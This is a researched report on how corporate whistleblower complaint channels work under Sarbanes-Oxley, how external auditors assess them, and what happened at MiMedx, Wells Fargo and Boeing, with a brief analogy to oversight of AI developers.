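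The number of reports also doesn't show how many frauds they expose. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Tipsters used web forms (46%) and email (34%) more than telephone hotlines (23%), so Soltes's decision to send his concerns online is less of a limitation.

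These figures support Section 301 less than they appear to. Nine in ten of the cases involved the theft or misuse of company assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements, although those had by far the largest median loss, at $1 million. The members volunteered their cases, so the sample is not random, and a tip may be a remark to a supervisor instead of a hotline report. Tips have also been the most common way fraud was detected in every edition since the first in 1996, six years before Congress required complaint procedures in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

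Soltes cites an earlier ACFE finding that frauds exposed by tips are caught sooner. In the 2016 edition, these frauds had typically lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. This is also a correlation. Employees may notice fraud sooner, or they may notice the kinds of fraud that are easier to see.

Employees also help expose large public scandals, but they are one source among several. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. All had led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. The researchers gathered about 800 news items per case to identify who had exposed it. Employees had done so in 17% of cases, ahead of the media and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%).

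Dyck and colleagues counted the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, as Enron's whistleblower because they were looking for whoever first set the public scandal in motion. Their method therefore cannot detect the best outcome of a complaint procedure, in which an employee's report leads an audit committee to stop a fraud early and no scandal or lawsuit follows. They acknowledged this limit.

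"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compared frauds that came to light before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The share revealed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and the share revealed by the SEC rose from 5% to 10%, but the paper found no evidence that the Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect. This counts against the idea that legal protection alone brings employees forward. The study is a poor test of Moberly's structural model, though, because most companies did not have to comply with the complaint rule until 2004, the last year of the data.

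Financial rewards made a clearer difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, whereas Section 301 offers no reward. False Claims Act cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries, although they could not rule out every alternative explanation.

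The same study explains why employees might want anonymity. Among the whistleblowers with known names, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Of all employee whistleblowers, 45% had not identified themselves individually. A structural model has to attract people who know about that risk.

### How far reports travel

None of these researchers followed reports as far as the audit committee. They would have needed both the committee's papers and the hotline's records, and companies rarely share either. Stubben and Welch could not read what the reporters had written because NAVEX withheld the free text to protect privacy. The available evidence concerns the people who handle a report before any director could see it.

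Those people can reach opposite conclusions from the same question. In Soltes's bribery question, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and he might later influence a zoning decision that affected the company. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer without it, 52% allowed the request and 47% refused. One ethics office saw the arrangement as good community relations, while another thought it might be an improper payment, which company policy forbade.

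Companies also disagreed about the invoices. One replied that failing to record them would be a form of financial fraud, while another considered the practice ordinary cash management as long as the company had accrued the expense. They could both be right, since Soltes had deliberately not said whether the expense was accrued. Companies treated the matter as serious in 18% of replies signed by a named person and 4% of the others. This may be because people take more care when they have to sign, or because companies assign a named person only to cases that already worry them.

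In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues studied more than two million internal reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand accounts than first-hand ones. The result surprised the researchers, who ran experiments to explain it. It should encourage employees who have heard about a problem but not seen it themselves, and it confirms that managers, not directors, normally decide whether a report is credible.

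Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes an earlier version of the study, in which a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large gap between companies, had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements.

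Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, read this as a sign that busy hotlines help management deal with problems before they reach court. That is plausible, but the finding is a correlation. A company that promotes its hotline may also train its managers better and treat its staff more fairly, and either would reduce lawsuits. Human resources complaints also dominate the data, so the pattern may have nothing to do with accounting.

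If their explanation is right, most of the benefit comes from telling management, which makes Moberly's route to the directors look less important. An executive who hears that a warehouse manager is harassing staff usually has good reason to stop it, but has much less reason to act on a report about the executive's own conduct. Frauds by owners and executives also had a median loss of $475,000 in ACFE's latest survey, more than nine times the median for ordinary employees. A company can therefore have a busy hotline that solves many problems but no way around management for the few reports that need one.

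### What directors do with a report

The experiment that focused most closely on directors can no longer count as evidence. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) reported that 83 experienced audit committee members had assessed an allegation that executives had falsified the accounts. The researchers varied whether the allegation was anonymous and how much it threatened the director's own reputation, and concluded that an anonymous report might be less effective than one from a known source.

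The journal retracted the paper in 2015. James Hunton had produced the data but provided nothing to support it, and his former employer, Bentley University, had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. His co-author Jacob Rose, whom Bentley's investigators did not implicate, said in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) that he had requested the retraction. Journals withdrew more than 30 of Hunton's papers that year, and *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature* identifies later work that relied on them. Nobody has shown that Hunton and Rose's conclusion is false, but their experiment is not evidence for it.

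The nearest usable study is *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), which Hunton did not co-author. It concerns the executives who run internal audit departments, as Cynthia Cooper did at WorldCom. The executives considered anonymous reports significantly less credible than signed ones. They were also more sceptical of allegations that someone had exploited substantial weaknesses in the company's controls, which reflect badly on internal audit, but they put more resources into investigating those allegations.

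That last result is encouraging because it suggests that people can doubt an embarrassing report and still look into it. It is unclear whether audit committee members would do the same. Internal auditors investigate for a living and have staff to send, while part-time directors have to ask someone else and may have approved the transaction in question, as Enron's directors had. If directors share the auditors' doubts about unsigned reports, anonymity will make employees more willing to come forward but also make their reports easier to dismiss. A hotline that lets directors question an anonymous reporter would reduce that problem.

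Reports about senior executives sometimes have consequences. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at Chemours, a chemicals company, that led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer. The SEC and the Justice Department opened investigations, and shareholders sued. Chemours disclosed in 2024 that senior executives had delayed payments to suppliers, partly to meet a cash-flow target that also affected their bonuses. The audit committee oversaw the internal review, which found no material misstatement in the accounts.

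The Chemours executives were doing much the same thing as the clerk's supervisor, so their case shows what directors can miss when someone else screens complaints first. A compliance officer who dismissed the tip as ordinary cash management could have been right about the accounts, but the directors might never have learned that their executives had a personal reason to delay the payments. This is only one case that made the news, so it doesn't show how often committees act.

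## How external auditors assess the complaint procedures

Researchers could not see what boards did with hotline reports, but an external auditor can ask for the hotline's log, the audit committee's papers and the investigators' files, and can decline to give an opinion if the company withholds evidence the audit needs. However, auditors examine complaint procedures only to assess the risk that the accounts could be materially wrong without anyone at the company noticing.

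### Why the channel is part of an audit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires two assessments of a company's internal control over financial reporting. Under Section 404(a), management assesses the controls each year and publishes its conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the external auditor examines the controls and issues a separate report. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains that Section 404(b) applies to companies the SEC classes as accelerated or large accelerated filers. Broadly, these have at least $75 million of publicly held shares and $100 million of annual revenue.

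Managers and auditors need a shared standard for internal controls, and most US companies use the framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and finance associations. One of the framework's five components is the control environment, which covers the integrity of the people at the top, the board's oversight and the lines of authority. Every other control depends on it. A rule that two people must approve an entry is worth little if both, like WorldCom's accountants, expect to lose their jobs for refusing.

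The 2013 edition of the framework also has one principle on communication within the company and another on communication with outsiders. The guidance under the internal principle mentions whistleblower hotlines as a separate channel for when the normal ones fail. Companies do not have to follow every part of this guidance, but an auditor can fairly ask what a company without a working hotline uses instead.

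COSO's framework covers a company's operations, legal compliance and accounts, but an audit under Section 404(b) ordinarily covers only the accounts and whatever materially affects them. A manufacturer that suppresses reports of faulty brakes could therefore have effective internal control over financial reporting, as long as its accounts reflect the cost of the faults.

### From Auditing Standard No. 2 to AS 2201

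External auditors assess complaint procedures under standards written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC approved the board's first standard on internal control, Auditing Standard No. 2, in June 2004. In the PCAOB's announcement (2004), its chairman, William McDonough, said auditors had "merely considered" internal controls in the past and would now have to test them in detail.

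Auditing Standard No. 2, which the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) reproduces, required auditors to evaluate every control specifically meant to address a fraud risk that could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts. Its examples included the code of conduct, internal audit's reporting line, and whether the company had adequate arrangements for handling complaints and taking confidential reports about accounting. The standard went further than Section 301, which had required only that such procedures exist, by having external auditors judge their quality.

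Auditors also had to assess the audit committee itself, as part of the control environment. They could consider whether its members were independent of management, how they dealt with the internal auditors and whether they asked the right questions and pursued the answers. Law Journal Newsletters (2004) called this one of the standard's most controversial provisions. It required auditors to assess the body that appoints them and sets their pay. The PCAOB tried to limit this problem by stating that evaluating the committee remained the job of the company's board, and that auditors had to consider the committee only to understand the company's controls.

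Companies complained that the new audits cost too much, and after three years the PCAOB replaced the standard with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), which applied to financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. It is now numbered AS 2201. Amendments due to take effect on 15 December 2026 change its paragraph on planning and add a new one, but they do not restore the old reference to complaints.

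Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors work from the top down, starting with the financial statements, then looking at controls that affect the whole company, and then choosing the accounts and individual controls that need testing. They are required to test a company-wide control only if it is important to their conclusion. A hotline has an important but indirect effect on the accounts, because a report leads to a correction only if someone acts on it.

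AS 2201's examples of fraud controls include checks on journal entries, unusual transactions, dealings with related parties and management's estimates, but not complaint procedures. The list is illustrative, so an auditor can still decide that complaint procedures matter enough to test. But a firm that spends little time on them is no longer neglecting something the PCAOB specifically named. The firm must still evaluate the control environment, including whether the board or audit committee understands and exercises its oversight responsibility.

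There is a reasonable case for the change, since companies receive few accounting complaints and a direct test of journal entries could have exposed WorldCom's fraud. But executives can override controls over entries, as Scott Sullivan did at WorldCom, and a complaint channel is one of the few controls that can work against them. The channel is most valuable to an audit when management is dishonest, which is also when an auditor has most reason to doubt the other controls.

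### What auditors must ask

PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the standard on identifying risks of misstatement, requires auditors of listed companies to ask about complaints, whether or not the company falls under Section 404(b). The auditor must ask management whether it has received tips or complaints about financial reporting, including any that came through the audit committee's whistleblower programme, and how it responded. The auditor must then ask the committee or its chair similar questions.

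By asking both management and the audit committee about complaints, an auditor can find ones that did not reach the directors, for example when the general counsel mentions six and the committee chair has heard of four. The PCAOB requires auditors to resolve such inconsistencies with evidence and to keep in mind that management is often best placed to commit fraud. Auditors must also ask internal auditors whether anyone has overridden controls, and ask other people in the company about suspected fraud, such as in-house lawyers, operating staff or employees who process unusual transactions. WorldCom's property accountants belonged to this last group, although it is impossible to know whether they would have told an auditor what they knew.

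The PCAOB's *AS 1301* also requires auditors to tell the audit committee about any complaints or concerns about accounting or auditing that came to their attention during the audit, and what they found when they looked into them. They must do this before they issue their report, and can tell the chair alone first if the matter is urgent. This gives employees another way to reach the committee without going through management. Under today's standard, if the concerns that Sherron Watkins raised with Arthur Andersen had reached the team auditing Enron, that team would have had to take them to the audit committee.

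How reliably auditors do this is less certain. PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications* reports that the board's staff keep finding a large number of deficiencies in what auditors tell committees. The finding covers all kinds of communications, so it doesn't measure how many complaints fail to reach the committee.

Section 10A of the Exchange Act, under which reports of an illegal act can go from the auditor to the board and then to the SEC, is broader than the complaint rule. According to PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), the auditor's duty to evaluate a possible violation applies whatever law is involved and whether or not the amount is material. The auditor has to find out what happened, if possible by asking managers senior to the people involved. If their answers are unsatisfactory, the auditor must consult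 the company's lawyers or other specialists and do further work if necessary.

Section 301 does not cover a hotline report alleging that a factory forged a safety certificate. If an auditor reads the report, however, the complaint may still reach the audit committee through the auditor's duties under Section 10A. The auditor must also consider whether to trust other statements from any managers who were involved.

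Auditors have a much narrower duty to look for illegal acts. They must design procedures to detect those that directly and materially affect the accounts, such as breaches of tax law. For other violations, they need only be aware that these may have occurred and follow up any specific information they receive. An auditor who asks to see only the accounting complaints may therefore never learn of the forged certificate. The PCAOB (2023) proposed to replace its standard on illegal acts and amend AS 2110, but its staff were still explaining the existing requirements to auditors in November 2024.

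### How an auditor might test the channel

The PCAOB has no checklist for hotlines, so an auditor who decides to test one applies the general methods of AS 2201, which separate a control's design from its operation. A control is badly designed if it would fail even when everyone followed it. It operates badly if the design is sound but people do not follow it, or if the person in charge lacks the authority or competence to make it work.

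The auditor can judge much of the design by reading the complaint policy, the audit committee's charter and the contract with the hotline vendor. These should specify who receives reports, who triages them, which ones must go to the committee and how quickly, and what happens when a complaint is about the person who does the triage. A policy that sends every accounting complaint to the chief financial officer is badly designed, even if that officer handles them promptly, because nobody else will see a complaint about that officer.

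Auditors next interview the committee's chair, the general counsel and the staff who run the hotline, preferably separately. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as proof that a control works. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. Paul Munter, the SEC's chief accountant, wrote in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022) that PCAOB inspectors had found auditors who responded to fraud risks only by making inquiries.

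To test whether the procedures work in practice, the auditor needs the complaint log and, ideally, the vendor's record of the reports it received. If the vendor received 43 reports and the company logged 40, three are missing from the log. The auditor can then compare the log with the papers sent to the committee, paying particular attention to closed cases with no file and cases that staff moved from "accounting" to "personnel". An auditor could also file a test report and see where it goes, much as Eugene Soltes did in his field study.

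The auditor then traces individual complaints from the first call to the outcome. Auditors already do this with ordinary transactions in a procedure called a walkthrough. They might follow a sale from the customer's order into the accounts, using the company's own documents and questioning staff at each important step. For a complaint, the auditor would check who investigated it, whether that person reported to anyone named in it, what evidence supported the conclusion, and when the audit committee learned of it. The sample should include reports that the company did not classify as accounting complaints, because the company's own staff decided how to classify them.

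Internal auditors can do some of this work, but the external auditor has to consider how objective they are. The PCAOB bars auditors from relying on people with little objectivity, however competent. A compliance department's review of its own complaint handling would be a poor substitute for an independent test.

### A worked example: 40 reports

Calder Instruments, an invented manufacturer, received 40 reports through its hotline last year, six of them about accounting. Its policy requires the general counsel to send every accounting report to the chair of the audit committee within five days. The auditor finds only four of the six in the committee's papers.

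The control applies only to accounting reports, and it failed for two of those six, or a third. The general counsel might instead count the two failures against all 40 reports, which gives 5%. The auditor would also read at least some of the other 34 reports. If staff had labelled one of them a personnel matter when it was about false invoices, and the committee had not seen it either, the control would have failed for three of seven accounting reports.

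One of the missing reports concerned $3,000 of false travel claims. Human resources investigated and recovered the money. The other report, which was anonymous, alleged that a regional sales director had told warehouse staff to ship goods that nobody had ordered, so that Calder could record the sales before the end of the year. The general counsel asked the director about it, accepted his denial and closed the case.

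Calder has a deficiency in operation, because the policy was sound but the general counsel did not follow it. If the policy had let him forward only the complaints he considered significant, the deficiency would have been in design, even if he had followed the policy perfectly. A new policy would fix a design deficiency, but it might not fix Calder's, because the general counsel might ignore that policy too.

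To judge severity, the auditor asks how likely it is that a misstatement would get past Calder's controls, and how large it could be. Suppose an error of $10 million would be material and the region recorded $30 million of sales in December. Those sales are large enough to contain a material error, so the severity depends on Calder's other controls. If finance staff outside the region reliably match every large shipment to a customer's order, they would probably catch a material error even when the hotline fails. If nobody makes such a check, there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, and so a material weakness, even if every December sale is genuine.

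The classification also determines who learns of the problem:

| What the auditor finds at Calder | Likely classification | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Both missing reports concerned small expense claims, and the general counsel overlooked them | Deficiency | Management, in writing; the committee learns that management has been told |
| The general counsel withheld the sales allegation, but a reliable check on orders would catch a material error | Significant deficiency, which is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the committee's attention | The audit committee, in writing |
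| The general counsel withheld the sales allegation, and no other control would catch a material error | Material weakness | Management and the committee, in writing; investors, through an adverse opinion |
| The committee received all six reports and pursued none of them, and the auditor concludes that its oversight is ineffective | Indicator of a material weakness | The full board, in writing; investors too, if the auditor confirms a material weakness |

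These are judgements, and two competent firms could disagree about the middle rows. The auditor also has to address the allegation itself by examining the December shipments instead of relying on the sales director's denial.

Timing could change the result because the auditor's opinion describes the controls at the end of the financial year. If Calder discovered the problem in June and had the vendor start sending accounting reports straight to the chair, the auditor could test the new arrangement over the following months and give a clean opinion in December. Investors might never learn that the general counsel had decided what the directors saw for half the year.

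### Disclosed weaknesses, and the case of MiMedx

Nobody appears to have counted how often companies disclose a material weakness in their complaint channel, and such a count would probably understate the problem. In the third row of the table, Calder would most likely disclose a weakness in its controls over sales, because that is where the accounts could go wrong, and might not mention the hotline. Another company might report a poor "control environment" without saying whether that included complaints. Companies do not have to publish significant deficiencies, and auditors do not have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness.

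Executives at MiMedx, a Georgia company that makes wound treatments from placental tissue, misled its auditor and mistreated people who complained. In 2016 sales staff alleged that MiMedx was recording sales to distributors too early, and the company dismissed two of them at the end of that year. In February 2018 it postponed its annual results while its audit committee investigated, and its chief executive, Parker Petit, and chief operating officer, William Taylor, left that summer. Ernst & Young took over as auditor in 2017 and resigned in December 2018 without completing an annual audit.

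The audit committee published a summary of its findings in May 2019. It reported that Petit, Taylor and other former executives had made false statements to the board and the auditors about dealings with the largest distributor, and that Petit and Taylor had taken action against employees who raised concerns. Later that year the SEC alleged that Petit, Taylor and the former chief financial officer had misled the auditors, members of the audit committee and outside lawyers who asked about the transactions. In 2020 a jury convicted Petit of securities fraud and Taylor of conspiracy.

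The MiMedx case shows why an auditor cannot rely on asking management about complaints, because the executives who answer may be the people accused. The same executives had misled the audit committee too, so it could not fully protect the auditor. The case does not prove that Ernst & Young resigned over MiMedx's handling of complaints, since doubts about the accounts and the executives would have been reason enough.

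### The limits of the audit

An auditor gives one opinion on internal control over financial reporting as a whole, and no separate opinion on the complaint channel. A clean opinion means that the auditor found no material weakness, and the auditor can give one without establishing that the channel worked or even testing it.

To classify a failure, an auditor also needs a measure of what counts as material. At Calder, the auditor could compare $30 million of exposed sales with a threshold of $10 million. An auditor of an AI developer's safety controls would need a comparable measure of harm to classify a missed safety report in the same way.

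The company pays for the audit, and an auditor who finds the audit committee's oversight ineffective has to tell the board that the auditor's own client is at fault. Auditors do have reasons to be candid, because the PCAOB inspects their work and investors can sue them over a bad audit. Those pressures work much better for serious failures that later become public than for complaints that nobody outside the company hears about.

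Fewer companies may soon need an outside auditor's opinion on their controls. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) describes a proposal of 19 May 2026 to require the opinion only of companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* gives the SEC's estimate that this would newly exempt 26.7% of the companies that file reports with it. Exempt companies would still need complaint procedures if they were listed, and their auditors would still have to ask about tips. The requirement also couldn't apply until a company had filed reports for at least 60 months, so if the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could go without an auditor's opinion on its controls for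 its first five years as a public company.

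## Wells Fargo and Boeing: complaints that were not about accounting

Section 301 required Wells Fargo and Boeing, as listed companies, to have procedures for complaints about accounting. But the most important complaints were about other things. Wells Fargo employees reported colleagues for opening accounts that customers had not requested, and Boeing employees doubted the safety of a new airliner. Wells Fargo had a hotline for reports of any misconduct, and its audit committee saw some of the results. Boeing's shareholders alleged that safety complaints at the company had no route to the board.

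### What Wells Fargo's employees reported

Wells Fargo's Community Bank division, which ran its branches, set targets for the number of products its staff sold and ranked them on the results. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts without customers' permission. Others moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look active, which the bank called simulated funding. In September 2016 the bank settled with the Los Angeles City Attorney and two federal regulators, and its independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to investigate.

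Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. It is a good source on the bank's executives but a weaker one on its board, because the directors were judging their own conduct. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, wrote that the report had "failed miserably" in its aims of finding the root causes, preventing a repeat and restoring trust.

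Wells Fargo recorded 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Allegations per employee nearly tripled. The counts include referrals as well as reports, and the directors published no separate figure for the bank's hotline, EthicsLine. From 2008, the largest category was products sold without the customer's knowledge or consent, which made up 39% of the total.

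Wells Fargo classified sales misconduct as a "sales integrity" issue, and staff often called it "gaming". The terms covered conduct ranging from tellers swapping credit for a sale to bankers forging customers' signatures, and they made it sound as if employees were cheating only the bank. In 2002 investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been gaming a sales promotion. Most people at the bank later remembered the case as one of false referral credits, although staff had also issued debit cards without customers' consent. Patricia Callahan, a senior executive who had dealt with the case, assumed that later reports of gaming also involved young employees manipulating the bonus system without harming customers.

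The bank handled individual allegations fairly well. The directors' lawyers found no sign that investigators had felt pressure to drop cases, and most of the dismissed employees whose files the lawyers read had admitted the misconduct. But the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff every year for sales misconduct without working out why it was so common. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the figure as proof that the other 99% were honest, but it counted only the employees the bank had caught.

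Two warnings did address the cause. In August 2004 a manager in the investigations group wrote that employees felt they could not meet their targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, and recommended lowering or dropping the targets. The memo reached the chief auditor, an in-house employment lawyer and people in the division, but the directors found no evidence that it went further. In 2011 the bank dismissed 13 bankers and tellers from a California branch, who wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the division. The problem did extend well beyond one branch, though the dismissed employees had an obvious reason to blame their managers.

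### What the audit committee saw

Wells Fargo's audit committee received EthicsLine reports as part of a quarterly document from the internal audit department. The document was 50 to 150 pages long and also covered money laundering, the integration of a bank that Wells Fargo had bought, and many other subjects. In most quarters it mentioned allegations or investigations about sales practices, alongside embezzlement, false expense claims and tellers who had forced their cash drawers to balance. A second quarterly report covered suspicious activity that the bank had reported to the authorities. In 2009, that second report listed sales cases under "False Statement", one of 21 categories.

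Most of the quarterly papers since 2005 had an executive overview, but sales conduct appeared in it only twice. It never appeared in the list of highlights that opened the papers from 2013. A director who relied on these summaries would have seen almost nothing about it, and the full papers contained only a short entry on it among many others.

The directors' report calls this unsurprising, because nobody thought the misconduct materially affected the financial statements, and the people responsible worked in branches, not in financial reporting. The numbers support the first reason. Consultants found that removing every suspect account lowered the bank's published measure of products per customer, which stood at 6.16 in late 2013, by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. Yet one regulator's order cited about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. An audit committee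 looking for threats to the financial statements could easily overlook a scandal of that size.

Wells Fargo went beyond Section 301 by accepting reports about anything, but the section's focus on accounting still seems to have shaped what the bank's audit committee noticed. Accepting more kinds of reports does little if the committee's members and staff rank them by their effect on the accounts.

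Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's own risk officer, also tried to tone the reports down. From late 2011 she challenged wording in the papers for the audit committee, and she complained that Michael Bacon, who ran internal investigations, made things sound much worse than they were. Bacon wrote that he had become good at answering her, so she may not have succeeded. In July 2012 he emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" and rising EthicsLine reports. The auditors did nothing about the email, and one later explained that he had assumed Bacon was dealing with it.

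Unedited reports might not have been enough. The lawyers later reread the whistleblower reports that the committee had received since 2011 and found nine descriptions of incidents that might have involved retaliation over sales practices. Wells Fargo's report mentions no director asking about them at the time.

### Two answers to the same question

Wells Fargo's directors took up sales practices because of a December 2013 Los Angeles Times article about the bank's branches in the city. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, told the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, to get involved. Loughlin had known of the pressure on staff since at least 2012. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, had told him that the sales targets were unrealistic, and Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, had then told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin.

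In February 2014, nearly ten years after the investigator's memo, management listed sales practices as a high risk in its papers for the board. A year later it lowered the rating to medium. In April 2015 Tolstedt told the risk committee that EthicsLine allegations about sales quality had fallen by 10% in 2014. She presented this as progress, although reports also fall when employees stop trusting a hotline. The committee found her presentation superficial and wanted her to return.

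The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015, and the risk committee asked how many employees the division had dismissed for sales misconduct. A draft for the committee's 19 May meeting gave about 1% a year. That figure was removed during a telephone call between the division and the bank's lawyers, and nobody the investigators interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that it was unreliable. The directors were instead told of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, so the directors learned of fewer than one in ten.

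A year later, in May 2016, the chief ethics officer sent members of the audit committee the division's totals for 2014 and 2015, after they had asked for the ethics office to be more involved. These figures were nearly complete, whereas the division responsible for the misconduct had given directors only a fraction of the answer when they asked. The ethics officer was still an executive, so the directors had not fully bypassed management, and the bank was by then negotiating with its regulators, which must have made the numbers harder to hide. Even so, the directors learned the five-year total, about 5,300, only from the settlements that September.

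### Retaliation, and where the reports went next

By April 2017 Shearman & Sterling had not identified a pattern of retaliation against employees who complained about sales practices, but this finding was provisional and based on a small review. The lawyers read ten files from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases and found no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation. They asked 11 former employees for interviews, and three agreed.

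The bank's own employment lawyers reviewed the files of 885 employees. Some had given EthicsLine their names and faced disciplinary action within 12 months, and others had told the media that the bank had punished them for speaking up. The lawyers flagged concerns in eight files, which Shearman & Sterling was still checking. An employee who calls a hotline and is later disciplined may have deserved it, especially at a bank with this much misconduct. A comparison with similar employees who had not called would have been a better test, but the report describes none. The method also could not cover anonymous callers, because the bank had no names to match to its personnel files.

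The board changed who would hear about such reports. A new ethics office would report to the full board at least twice a year, the human resources committee would oversee EthicsLine, and the corporate responsibility committee would receive more information about allegations involving customers. The changes made the bank less dependent on its audit committee, but they also split the evidence among several groups of directors, each of which might see only a few cases.

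The directors admitted that they should have centralised risk management earlier, demanded more detailed plans from executives and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They did not criticise the audit committee for how it handled years of EthicsLine reports.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, imposes a broader duty on directors than Section 301 does. Its courts developed this duty in a series of shareholder lawsuits.

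*Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, concerned a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists, but that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system or consciously ignore the one they have. Either breach requires bad faith, not just carelessness.

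In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell answered that it was subject to food regulation and that its managers dealt with the inspectors, but the court let the case proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so its directors had to make a good faith effort to monitor it themselves.

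### The allegations against Boeing's board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. They relied on both *Caremark* and *Marchand*, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021).

The directors asked the Court of Chancery to dismiss the case, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn largely refused. At that stage, a judge assumes the shareholders' factual claims are true and decides whether they would justify a lawsuit. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the claims were true. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that Zurn had ruled on a partial record. But Delaware law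 had let the shareholders inspect Boeing's internal records, including board minutes, before they drew up the complaint.

The facts alleged in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) resemble those at Blue Bell. No board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, according to Study Buddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary for law students. The audit committee oversaw mainly financial risk. Employees could report safety concerns to managers but had no channel to the directors. Managers allegedly received complaints about the 737 MAX before the first crash and did not pass them on.

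A Boeing engineer who doubted the aircraft's flight-control software had no equivalent to the Section 301 procedures that an accountant could use to report a doubtful invoice.

This was slow to change after the first crash, on 29 October 2018. The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in an optional call. According to the shareholders, the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and paid more attention to the effect on Boeing's reputation and business. In February 2019 the directors considered an investigation of their own but postponed it, and a second aircraft crashed the following month.

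Zurn let both versions of the claim proceed. She found the allegations sufficient to support claims that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warning signs between the first and second crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The missing complaint channel was one of several facts that counted against the directors, and the ruling does not establish that a board must have one.

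### The settlement, and a second lawsuit

The shareholders and directors settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to change its board. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later decision, lists the changes. An independent Aerospace Safety Committee, which the board had formed after the second crash, would oversee the safety of Boeing's products. A new safety organisation inside the company would report to that committee and to the chief engineer. At least three directors had to have relevant experience, such as in aviation or engineering, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

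Boeing also created two programmes, Speak Up and Ombudsman, through which employees could report unsafe practices confidentially. The directors heard about Speak Up mainly through management's updates. In one update, management mentioned a report that workers might have installed fasteners wrongly on a wing. In another, in December 2023, management noted that employees had made fewer reports than in 2022.

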